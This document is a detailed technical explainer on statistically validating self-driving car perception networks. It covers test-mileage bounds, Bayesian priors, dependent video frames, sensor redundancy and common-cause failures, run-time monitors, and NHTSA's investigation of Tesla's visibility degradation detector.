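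The estimate also depends on how finely the developer defines a condition. If every combination of coat, background and weather counts as a separate condition, nearly all of them will appear only once and the estimate will approach 100%. If "bad visibility" is a single condition, the estimate may fall to zero although the developer has learned very little. The developer should therefore fix the categories before looking at the data, and choose them so that different categories call for different remedies. Someone also has to notice the misses, for example by comparing the network's output with human labels.

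Finally, the estimate covers only the probability of a new condition and leaves out how much harm it would do. A single unknown condition that makes the car miss every child in a certain kind of costume could do more harm than several that delay detection slightly. After retraining, a developer who kept all the recordings can run the new network on them and count again, provided none of them were used to train it.

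## How much test data shows that errors are rare enough?

For each condition on the developer's list, someone still has to show that errors are rare enough. Even if a long test produces no errors, the strength of that evidence depends on how many independent trials the test contains.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a perception module fails with probability $\alpha$ in each trial, where a trial can be a mile, an approach to a stopped car or a recorded scene. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-\alpha)^n$. To claim that the failure probability is below $\alpha$, the developer has to make $n$ so large that a worse module would rarely get through. If $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance of such a lucky pass, then

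$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For small $\alpha$, $\ln(1-\alpha)$ is close to $-\alpha$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so at 95% confidence the developer needs about $3/\alpha$ trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1%, the exact number is 299 if no failures occur and 473 if one does.

The 95% means that a module that misses the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the module meets the limit with 95% probability. A module exactly at the limit would also nearly always fail. To have an even chance of passing, a module has to be about 4.3 times better than the limit.

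Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when it follows repeated attempts. If a developer changes the software after each failed test and starts the test again, but the changes never bring the error rate below the limit, each version still has up to a 5% chance of passing. After 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed can exceed one half.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known application of the bound is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

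This distance is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated distances for fleets that have failures, and for events more common than deaths.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
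| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, when it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion. The death rate for human drivers also changes while the test is running, having fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish before release how safe these cars are in terms of deaths and injuries.

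Similar reasoning gives an estimate of 6.62 billion km for motorway driving. Fatal accidents on German motorways happened about once every 662 million km driven, and a car about twice as safe would need to drive roughly ten times that distance to have a 50% chance of proving it is safer. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) still use the figure in *Connected Dependability Cage*. At the two data rates they quote, 33 and 426 GB per kilometre, recording that distance would produce between 0.2 and 2.8 billion terabytes.

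Waymo's 271 million driverless miles now almost equal the RAND minimum, but mostly by coincidence. The minimum applies only if no deaths occur over those miles and the failure rate stays constant, but Waymo has changed its software many times and drove these miles in five metropolitan areas.

More common events provide more evidence. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo collected this evidence by running a driverless service, but Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer can show before launching one, so the evidence doesn't refute them.

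### What prior evidence can save

The zero-failure bound does not use anything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution representing what an assessor already believes about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so an assessor who chooses one for mathematical convenience may bias the conclusion toward optimism without noticing.

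Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more careful version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal. The method then searches all the priors that fit this belief for the one that gives the least favourable answer. After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the death rate is at most $p$ is no lower than

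$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the goal and $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the car meets it. In the least favourable case, the car either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than $p$, and the formula weighs these two possibilities against each other.

In their main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the test only has to show that it is as safe as they are. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car meets the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of RAND's classical figure. With 10% prior confidence, the test needs 476 million miles. The same formula gives 273 million miles for 50% prior confidence, so an undecided assessor needs almost as many miles as RAND's figure.

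The reduction in testing is therefore only as well justified as the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. This is reasonable for faults the subsystem can detect, but it helps much less when no part of the car has detected a pedestrian.

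No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the stated belief always leaves open that the car is no better than $\varepsilon$. The method is also very sensitive to failures. By the corresponding formula, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, whereas the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to about 435 million. In that case, the least favourable prior gives the good car a rate of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a single death makes it nearly certain that this is not the good car. This seems too harsh, and it depends on the 10¹⁵ figure, which the assessor has to choose.

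Assessors can also use evidence from another place, season or software version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and now moves to a second city.

| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles for the first city because the assessor has a weaker belief about the second. The assessor had 90% confidence that the car met its goal in the first city, but believes only that it is no worse in the second.

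*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the approach to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are difficult, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less.

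This example moves from a harder season to an easier one. A developer with plenty of dry-weather data and very little from rain has to go from easier conditions to harder ones, usually with no good reason to believe that rain is no worse. When confidence in that belief is low enough (10% or less in the two-city example), the method guarantees nothing, so it helps least in the conditions where errors are most likely to cluster.

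### The average depends on the mix

Take an invented network that is wrong in 0.1% of frames in dry weather and 5% in rain. If 2% of the test data are rainy, its average error rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 5\% \approx 0.2\%$$

If the car then works in a city where it rains during 20% of driving, the average is

$$0.80 \times 0.1\% + 0.20 \times 5\% \approx 1.1\%$$

That is more than five times the rate in the test. More data with the same 2% share of rain would only make the misleading figure more precise.

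The same problem affects road mileage. If, for illustration, 2% of Waymo's miles were in heavy rain, that would be about 5.4 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles could only show that the death rate in heavy rain is below about 55 per 100 million miles, which is 50 times the human average.

Developers who measure each condition separately can record far more rain than a typical car would encounter, as long as they weight the results by how often it rains in real driving. Salay and colleagues also let the formula linking single-frame errors to dangerous runs of errors differ between conditions.

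Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how quickly data can run short when split up. They trained the large version of YOLOv12 on the BDD100K road images and measured how many of the people in the validation images the model detected.

| Condition | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
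| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure looks very certain because it rests on almost 25,000 people, but only 22 of them were in fog at dawn or dusk. The raw share for fog is 23%. Herd and colleagues' Bayesian estimate is slightly higher because it starts from an even prior, which has more influence when there are few observations. They had only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple count would give a detection rate of 0% for that condition, but their estimate is 33%, with very large uncertainty.

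They suggest keeping the car out of fog at dawn and dusk or collecting more data in that fog first. They also list this condition among those where performance appears adequate but the evidence is thin, which is hard to reconcile with 17 misses out of 22. If the 22 observations were independent, a 95% interval for the detection rate would run from about 8% to 45%, well below the figure for clear days. Their independence is doubtful, though, because several of these people may have been in the same foggy image.

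### Why 4,000 frames are not 4,000 trials

Video makes the dependence much stronger. In nuScenes, a public driving dataset, each scene lasts about 20 seconds and has an annotated frame every half second. The roughly 40 annotated frames in a scene show many of the same cars on the same road in the same weather.

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, when they interviewed several people from the same household or village. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual correction, the design effect, which Kish proposed in 1965:

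$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(B-1)$$

Here $B$ is the number of frames per recording, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in errors that lies between recordings. If $\rho$ is 0, frames from the same recording are no more alike than frames from different ones, and if it is 1, all frames in a recording are right or wrong together. Dividing the total number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise average. The results for 100 recordings of 40 frames each are as follows.

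| $\rho$ | Design effect | 4,000 frames are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | about 820 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | about 195 |
| 1 | 40 | 100 |

In the last row, 4,000 frames without an error support a limit of 3%. Someone who treated the frames as independent would claim 0.075%.

Putting the corrected number into the zero-failure bound is not strictly valid. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) explains that such a number matches the precision of an estimate and cannot exactly replace the sample size in a guarantee. The number also depends on which quantity is being estimated. In one experiment on documents, 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating a 95th percentile.

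If a test produces no errors, the developer cannot use it to measure how strongly errors cluster. Without good evidence about $\rho$ from elsewhere, it is safer to count each recording as one trial.

### Moving a lidar detector into the rain

Patel and Jung (2026) show how much this choice matters in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They examined a detector that discards its uncertain detections, checking whether a setting that keeps errors below a limit in one condition also does so in another.

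The detector finds cars in lidar data using four PointPillars networks, each trained from a different random starting point. A detection counts only if at least three of the four networks contribute a box. One uncertainty score rises when the networks disagree about the car's position and size, and another rises when they have little confidence that a car is there. The detector rejects every detection whose score is above a threshold.

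The performance target limits the share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts, averaged over frames. Before computing any results, Patel and Jung set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, plus looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. For each limit, they used Learn then Test to choose an acceptance threshold that, with at least 95% probability, keeps the error share within the limit on new data of the same kind. They then applied each threshold unchanged in another condition and calculated a confidence interval for the error share there.

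| Confidence interval in the new condition | Outcome | What the developer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely at or below the limit | Target applicable | Use the threshold, if the detector still reports enough real cars |
| Entirely above the limit | Target not applicable | Choose a new threshold, restrict the function or add protection elsewhere |
| On both sides of the limit | Not determined | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

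The third outcome is useful because it stops a developer from reading a lack of evidence as a pass.

Patel and Jung used 6,019 frames from 150 nuScenes scenes and 3,769 frames from 45 drives in KITTI, an older public collection. They transferred thresholds between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the two collections, each with its own trained detector. They repeated everything with five random splits of the data and counted the evidence in two ways.

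| | Each frame is one trial | Each recorded sequence is one trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes that were applicable or not applicable | 168 of 240 | 5 of 240 |
| Could the data show that a 1% target was met? | Yes, after some moves | No |
| Could they show that a target was not met? | Yes, after some moves | No |

With results counted in frames, moving one threshold from nuScenes to KITTI missed the 1% target in all five divisions. Moving a threshold between near and far distances also missed it in some divisions. Moving a threshold into rain caused failures only at the looser limits. At 10%, thresholds moved into rain and into far distance failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two scores, while those moved in the opposite direction always passed.

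Nearly all of these results disappear when the data are counted in sequences. The five that remain are passes at the 10% limit on nuScenes. Neither collection could show that any of the three target limits was met.

The frame-based failures are probably still a real warning. Randomly dividing the data by frame can put nearly identical frames into both the data used to choose a threshold and the data used to test it, so Patel and Jung also ran a version that kept each sequence whole but still counted frames. The failures that had appeared in at least four of the five divisions recurred. Leakage between the two parts is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the stated error probability is still not justified, because the frames within each part remain dependent.

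A detector could also pass the test while discarding most of its correct detections. At the 1% limit, thresholds that still met the target after a move accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector that rejected everything would meet the target but give the planner no objects to avoid. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, on missed objects, which is probably the more important of the two in most situations.

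### A quality score that did not fall

Researchers often judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On nuScenes, the change from clear weather to rain had the following effect when the score was based on confidence and the threshold was chosen at the 10% limit.

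| | Clear weather | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| Wrong detections before rejection | 33% | 42% |
| Wrong detections among all accepted ones | 12% | 17% |
| The same share, averaged over frames | 9% | 17% |

AUROC rose slightly although the accepted detections got worse. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks wrong detections above correct ones, and that ranking hardly changed. The detector produced more wrong detections in rain, so more of them scored below the threshold and were accepted.

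A short calculation confirms this. In clear weather, about 33% of detections were wrong before rejection, and 12% of the accepted detections were wrong. If the threshold accepts the same fractions of wrong and correct detections in rain, raising the initial share of wrong detections to 42% gives about 17% after rejection, which is what Patel and Jung measured. The average over frames rose more steeply because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames.

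AUROC fell for far cars on KITTI, from 0.915 to 0.845. It was misleading again when the threshold was moved from nuScenes to KITTI. AUROC was much higher on KITTI (0.905) than on nuScenes (0.749), so a developer who checked only AUROC would have expected the threshold to work better there. But the threshold failed because typical uncertainty values were lower on KITTI, and it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%.

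### 368 sequences in the rain

The zero-failure bound explains why the sequence count settled so little. Patel and Jung allow a 5% chance of error when choosing a threshold and 2.5% for a wrong pass in the test. For the 1% limit, the test needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln 0.99} \approx 367.04$$

so 368 independent sequences, all free of accepted errors. The choice of threshold needs another 299, because the test requires separate data.

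| Limit on wrong detections | Sequences to choose a threshold | Sequences to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

The nuScenes validation data contain 24 daytime rain scenes, which left 9 to 12 for each part. Even if the detector made no errors in 12 test scenes, those scenes could only support an upper limit of about 26% on its error rate.

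The bound is strict partly because it must hold however errors are distributed, even if a detector is perfect in 99 sequences and completely wrong in the hundredth. If the developer could prove that no sequence ever has more than 20% wrong detections, the minimum for the test would fall from 368 to 72. But that assumption rules out severe clustering, so it would need strong evidence of its own.

Some of the study's results are specific to its detectors. PointPillars dates from 2019, and Patel and Jung trained the nuScenes networks for about half the usual time. After the vote among the four networks, the combined detector found 40% of the annotated cars on nuScenes, compared with 86% on KITTI. A better detector would probably produce fewer wrong detections and keep more of the correct ones. It would still need at least 368 test sequences, since that number does not depend on the detector.

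The evidence about rain is weaker than the evidence about sample size. The rain scenes were recorded in different places and traffic than the clear ones, so rain may not have caused the extra errors. The label "rain" does not show how hard it was raining, or whether rain was still falling or the road was only wet. Some apparently wrong detections may have been real cars that nobody had annotated. The 150 scenes are not fully independent either, because several can come from the same vehicle on the same day.

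A developer who wants to rely on many conditions at once needs more data for each, because the chances of a wrong pass add up. With 20 conditions, keeping the total chance of a wrong pass at 2.5% raises the minimum from 368 to 666 test sequences per condition, or 13,320 altogether. Splitting the requirement between two sensors would reduce these numbers only if their errors were independent.

Recording time is a small part of the problem. At 20 seconds each, the 667 rain sequences needed to choose and test one threshold would take less than four hours to record. But they could not all come from a single drive, because they have to cover many different showers, streets and days. Annotators would then have to mark the cars in about 27,000 frames.

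## Can a second sensor or a self-check catch what the network misses?

Showing that errors are rare enough can take hundreds of independent recordings for each condition, so developers have good reason to look for protection outside the network. Suppose a camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a separate lidar network also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same pedestrian once in a million. The developer needs about 3,000 failure-free trials of each network to support the two separate rates at 95% confidence, but would need about three million to show the combined rate directly.

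The benefit of adding a second channel (a complete path from a sensor to a list of objects) depends on the channels failing independently. A common cause is one condition, such as fog, that makes several supposedly separate channels fail together. Monitors that check the network for errors can have the same problem, because the condition that makes the network fail may also make the monitor fail.

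### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Reliability researchers studied this problem in ordinary software in the 1980s, when the proposed approach was to have several teams write the same program separately and combine the versions' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that separate teams do not guarantee independent failures because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

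Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a version from a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. If two teams work separately, both versions fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The squared mean is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

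The same formula applies to two perception channels with the same weakness. Suppose each misses 10% of pedestrians in low sun, which makes up 1% of driving, and none at other times. Each channel then has an average miss rate of 0.001, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian with probability 10⁻⁶. Adding the variance of 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ raises that probability to 10⁻⁴, a hundred times as high.

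Littlewood and Miller extended the formula in 1989 to channels built in deliberately different ways:

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative if one channel tends to do well where the other does badly. Two channels that each have an average miss rate of 0.001 can therefore give very different combined protection, depending on the covariance.

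| Where the two channels miss pedestrians | Both miss the same one |
| --- | --- |
| Under different conditions that never coincide | never |
| Independently, under all conditions | 10⁻⁶ |
| Only in low sun, independently within it | 10⁻⁴ |
| Only in low sun, and always the same pedestrians | 10⁻³ |

In the last row, the second channel adds nothing. Testing each channel alone would give the same result, 0.001, in all four cases.

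*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version ran on the same million random inputs. The versions were quite reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Redundancy may still help, but nobody can calculate its benefit by multiplying the failure rates.

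Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has made the best-known case for redundant perception in cars. It develops one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, and each is meant to support driving on its own. Mobileye argues that developers need far less data to validate the two subsystems than to validate one combined system.

The argument does not need perfect independence. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye let the joint failure rate be up to $c$ times the product of the separate rates. In the low-sun example, $c$ is 100. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours, the pair fails once in 100 million hours when $c$ is 1 and once in a million hours when $c$ is 100.

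Keeping the subsystems separate is sensible because it lets engineers measure each one and count how often both are wrong. The weak point is $c$, because confirming by ordinary driving that joint failures occur only once in 100 million hours would take about as much driving as the argument was supposed to save.

Testing both channels under the conditions most likely to affect both requires less testing. If 300 independent approaches in low sun produce no joint miss, the developer can claim a joint miss rate of at most 1% in low sun. Since low sun is 1% of driving, it contributes at most 10⁻⁴ to the overall rate. But this works only for conditions the developer has already listed.

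### Camera, lidar and radar

Two sensors of different types share fewer weaknesses than two of the same type because they rely on different physics. The table is a rough guide, since the size of each effect varies with the model.

| Condition | Effect on camera | Effect on lidar | Effect on radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low sun | strong | usually small | none |
| Darkness | strong beyond the headlights | none | none |
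| Dense fog or dust | strong | strong | small |
| Pedestrian mostly hidden by a parked car | strong | strong | usually strong |

Lidar therefore helps a camera much more in low sun than in fog, which fits the finding by Zendel and colleagues that the two sensors share many risk factors. For the hidden pedestrian, the common cause is the sensors' position. They are all mounted in nearly the same place, so the parked car blocks them all.

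Both channels can also fail for the same reason when the cause is unrelated to the sensors. If annotators mark people in the camera images and copy the labels to the lidar data, anyone they miss is unlabelled in both networks' training data. The channels may use the same map or clock, and they usually feed the same planner.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how far the errors of redundant networks overlap. Networks that performed the same task made correlated errors even when they had different designs and separate training data. Training them to make independent errors did not remove the correlation. Giving them different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced it more, but not enough to cut the test data needed by as much as independent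 errors would.

Those experiments used three-dimensional digits, so the size of the effect may be quite different on roads. Few published studies measure how often real cameras, lidar and radar miss the same pedestrian. Researchers could measure this with existing data, because nuScenes contains recordings from all three sensors. They would train a separate network for each sensor and count the joint misses under each condition.

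### The case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Electrek, a news site often critical of Tesla, reports in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the decision in messages to the site's editor. He argued that vision had become so good that adding radar made the combined signal worse, and that cars would be safer without it.

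A second sensor creates disagreements that the software has to resolve. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of obstacles and report one phantom obstacle per 1,000 km, and that their errors are all independent.

| What makes the car brake | Missed obstacles | Phantom braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor on its own | 1% | once per 1,000 km |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | once per 500 km |
| Two sensors in agreement | about 2% | very rare |

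If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer obstacles but brakes more often for obstacles that aren't there. If both have to agree, it misses more obstacles than it would with one sensor. Older car radar has poor angular resolution and can confuse a bridge or an overhead sign with an obstacle on the road, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the radar does more harm than good.

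The night tests by Kidd and Spivey also give some support to the camera-only side. The Subaru, by far the best of the three cars, was the only one without forward radar. The braking logic of the Honda and the Mazda may have required the camera to confirm that the object was a person, in which case the radar could not make up for the camera's miss. But the tests compared whole cars, so they do not show that removing the radar would have helped.

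The argument is much weaker when the radar is good. Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek's editor replied that such radar already existed, and reports that Musk did not answer that point. Tesla engineers had reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

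Weißenberg (2026) writes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither Tesla's cars nor those that combine several sensors, such as Waymo's, reliably recognise unusual scenarios. This is plausible, because a second sensor mainly helps when the first receives too little information. If both sensors detect an object clearly but neither network has learned what it is, the extra data may not help much. The case for adding radar is considerably stronger for handling glare, fog and dust.

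### What a car can check while driving

A run-time monitor checks the perception module during the drive. The simplest one uses the network's own confidence scores. A low score can flag a doubtful detection, but when the network misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no detection to score. Patel and Jung's results in rain show that agreement among similar networks is not a reliable check either.

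Another kind of monitor looks for inputs that differ from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a European traffic sign detector to show why this is difficult:

- A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the network has seen too few examples to learn it.
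- Another sign was in the training data, but the chosen training settings left the network unable to recognise it.

A monitor that compares images with the training data has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one, but little chance of flagging the last sign, because those images resemble the training data. Low sun can cause the same problem. If the training data contain thousands of backlit scenes, the monitor will classify glare as normal, although the network may still miss a pedestrian in a washed-out image.

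Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues describe "covariate shift", in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. One example is a network trained on daytime data and used at night. Some of these shifts hardly affect the network's accuracy, so a monitor that flags every shift will raise many unnecessary alarms.

The design by Aslam and colleagues combines a check for unfamiliar objects with a comparison of channels. Several different AI models each produce a list of objects from the sensor data. A "function monitor" compares the lists, and a voter excludes any model that deviates from the others beyond limits derived from a hazard analysis. The software then merges the remaining lists.

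If a separate "anomaly monitor" finds an object unlike those in the training data, the car switches to a fallback that does not use AI. The fallback groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. Both monitors also record the scene whenever they raise an alarm, so developers can use it for retraining. Aslam and colleagues have tested both monitors in real vehicles.

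The fallback is not trained on data, so gaps in training data cannot cause it to fail. It still has lidar's physical limits, so fog that hides a pedestrian from the AI models may also hide them from the fallback. The fallback could also group a person leaning against a parked car into the same cluster as the car.

If glare makes two of three models miss a pedestrian, a voting system may exclude the one that was right. It would be safer to slow down when even one credible model reports a possible obstacle in the car's path, though this would cause more phantom braking.

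### Correcting the output instead of raising an alarm

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, propose a method that changes the network's output. They first collect examples of how the output differs from the truth in various kinds of weather. From these, a second network learns which true situations could lie behind each output:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

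Here $M(x)$ is the set of outputs the perception module might give when the true situation is $x$, and $M^{-1}(y)$ is the set of situations that could have produced the output $y$. The car acts as if the true situation were the riskiest one in $M^{-1}(y)$. If the module reports a vehicle 30 m ahead and the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 35 m, the car acts as if the vehicle were 22 m away.

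Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if it is safe with perfect perception, the set always contains the true situation, and any action that is safe in a riskier situation is also safe in a less risky one. The last assumption is reasonable for a car following another on an otherwise empty road, but less so with a lorry close behind, because braking hard for a vehicle that is further away than assumed could cause a rear-end collision.

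The method was tested in a simulator with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios.

| Source of the car's information | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
| --- | --- |
| True positions from the simulator | 54 |
| Perception networks | 9 |
| Perception networks with correction | 42 |

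The nine scenarios that were safe without correction were all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe ones safe. The car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect information, so the correction did not work simply by making it drive very slowly.

In the other 12 scenarios, the true situation fell outside the calculated set at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true situation 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires it to do so every time. The result also depended heavily on the steering controller. The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. A developer therefore cannot validate the error bounds once and assume they will work with any controller.

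The method is promising for errors in distance or lane position, where developers can measure how wrong the output tends to be. It is harder to apply when the network reports no vehicle, unless the set for "no vehicle" includes situations with a vehicle ahead. The bounds come from recorded data, so they are least trustworthy in conditions the recordings do not cover.

### False alarms and what happens after an alarm

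Every monitor needs a threshold, and no threshold eliminates both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose perception becomes dangerously poor once in 1,000 hours of driving, and a developer can choose between two thresholds.

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous episodes detected | 95% | 60% |
| False alarms | one in 10 hours | one in 200 hours |
| False alarms for each real one | about 105 | about 8 |

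A more sensitive monitor looks better in a safety test, but a driver who has heard many false alarms may ignore the next warning. In a robotaxi, each false alarm could cause an unnecessary stop. The developer may raise the alarm threshold to reduce complaints, and the monitor will then miss more dangerous episodes. A fair evaluation has to report the rates of both false alarms and missed episodes, separately for glare, fog and other conditions.

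The right response to an alarm depends on who is driving. In a supervised car, the alarm has to give the driver enough time to react and brake. At 100 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 90 m to stop. The alarm must come more than three seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and earlier if the driver is not watching the road.

A driverless car has to respond by itself, and slowing down is often a good first response. If fog reduces the distance at which the network reliably detects obstacles to 40 m, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop within that distance from 64 km/h. If the distance falls to 20 m, the highest safe speed is about 43 km/h. The car therefore needs an estimate of this distance, which is more useful than a simple alarm.

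If slowing down is not enough, the car can carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or stopping in its lane. Stopping on a fast road in fog is also dangerous, because following drivers cannot see far either. The design by Aslam and colleagues also lets a remote operator change the driving mode, stop the car or drive it. Remote help suits a car that has already stopped better than one that is a second away from hitting a pedestrian.

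### Tesla's visibility detector

An NHTSA investigation concerns a monitor that appears to have failed along with the perception it monitored. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

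NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an investigation after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits a report on the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to the detector |
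| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September for eight of the answers |

By March 2026, the case covered nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary stage, says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the alert came too late or not at all. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

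Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. Affecting a crash also doesn't necessarily mean preventing it, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts in time.

In 2024, NHTSA described the possible defect in Tesla's FSD as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. It now describes the defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Its engineering analysis covers both the original detector and the updated one, along with six more incidents that may be related. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the agency must complete this analysis before it can seek a recall.

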